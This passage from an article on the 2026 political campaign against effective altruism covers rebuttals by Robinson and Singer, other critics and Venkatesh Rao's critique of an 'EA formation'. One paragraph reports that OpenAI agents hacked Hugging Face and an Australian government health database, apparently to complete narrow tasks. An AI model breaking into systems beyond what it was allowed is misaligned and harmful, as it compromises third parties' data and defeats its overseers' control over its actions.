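EA has no leader or official spokesperson. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, told AFP that this is a good thing even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told". Meanwhile, the New York Post had called the movement a "wacky cult", and the Daily Caller had called it "The AI Doomsday Cartel".

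Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, accepted part of the blame. He said EA's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes" and that the movement could explain them better. He agreed that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis but said it would be false to equate EA with it, because global health has received much more money for many years. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion commitment to global health in 2026 supports this claim.

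Singer was angrier, and accused the administration of cutting foreign aid while attacking a movement whose donors have given $1.4 billion to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives. Those donations refute the charge that effective altruists do nothing for the living, but they don't resolve Sankar's complaint about the movement's influence over AI or show that its beliefs about superintelligence are right.

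He also argued that events had proved the movement right. Effective altruists had warned a decade earlier that AI might not do what people want, and OpenAI's agents had since hacked the AI company Hugging Face and an Australian government health database. The hacks support that warning, but they are much weaker evidence for extinction, because an agent can break into a database to complete a narrow task without wanting to harm anyone. Singer obscures this difference when he defines misalignment as a "propensity to want to destroy humanity", since most misaligned AI would simply have goals that differ from its makers'.

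People with no sympathy for Trump also criticized effective altruism. One Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were crazy and dangerous. In October, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite embraced EA because it justified the "antisocial oligarchy they wanted to build for themselves". The White House had made nearly the opposite charge, that EA threatens the industry's growth. In November, Williams complained that the movement was too close to AI companies to stop them.

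### Rao's criticism from the neighbourhood

The writer Venkatesh Rao has blogged alongside the rationalist community for nearly 20 years. He rejects its basic ideas but has friends in it whom he considers at least as honest as himself. His *EA Safety* (Rao, 2026), published on 17 September, makes a more careful version of the claim that one ideology is at work. It describes an "EA formation" that includes philanthropy, rationalism, longtermism, AI safety and parts of the AI industry. Rao cares whether these ideas and methods have shaped how a person acts, and he thinks arguments about membership soon become pointless. By that test, the Amodeis' denials would do little to show that the ideas hadn't influenced them.

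Rao worries about the formation's style of moral reasoning, though he doesn't think its aims are bad. He considers the reasoning abstract and short of evidence, yet people are strongly expected to act on its conclusions. He argues that people in the formation are good at expressing uncertainty within a model but bad at doubting the model itself. In his view, they will readily lower an estimate from 80% to 60%, but find it much harder to admit that people from another culture or moral tradition might see something the formation's framework can't represent.

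Someone might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, with a range from 5 to 50%, and multiply it by the value of all future lives. Even that wide range doesn't account for the possibility that adding up future lives is the wrong way to think about what people owe one another. Bostrom reaches the same conclusion with each of his estimates of the future population because he always assumes that the value of lives can be added up.

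Rao's description fits some parts of the movement better than others. "Low-empiricism" is an odd label for people who compare charities by measured results. EA Forum users also argue at length about the premises, including whether goodness has a ceiling and whether it matters that future people exist at all. Rao might answer that these debates prove his point. MacAskill and Assadi consider averaging across conflicting moral theories, which turns a moral disagreement into a calculation. He has a good case, though both philosophers found reasons to distrust that way of averaging.

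Sankar wants Americans to resist a group that he thinks is trying to rule them, whereas Rao wants other people and institutions to check and balance the formation as its power grows. Rao's remedy would leave effective altruists free to keep arguing for whatever they like.

### What the public thinks

Forlini describes the attacks on EA as a way to discredit wider anxiety about AI before Congress legislates in response. Critics call the campaign a distraction from that anxiety, and some worry that it will break up the emerging bipartisan agreement on AI rules. If those were its aims, the early results were poor. To Forlini, anti-AI sentiment seems to have grown since the campaign started. But a single poll can't show a rise, and people were also hearing about the resignations and the hacks in those weeks, so it would be hard to say how much of any change was due to Trump.

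Opinion of AI is also a poor guide to opinion of effective altruism. Singer cites The Economist for the claim that most people familiar with EA's tenets support it, but he doesn't say how many people are familiar with them. If 10% of Americans know what EA is and 60% of them approve, supporters make up only 6% of the public, and the other 90% have no informed opinion for the White House to change. People who chose to learn about EA are probably also more sympathetic to it than others would be if they learned about it.

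The campaign may have changed the first of those numbers more than the second. Robinson said in November that the movement was "on an up" after several difficult years, and pointed to attendance at its New York conference, held a month after the Defense Department's post. He saw the scrutiny as an opportunity because "people are curious to learn about us now".
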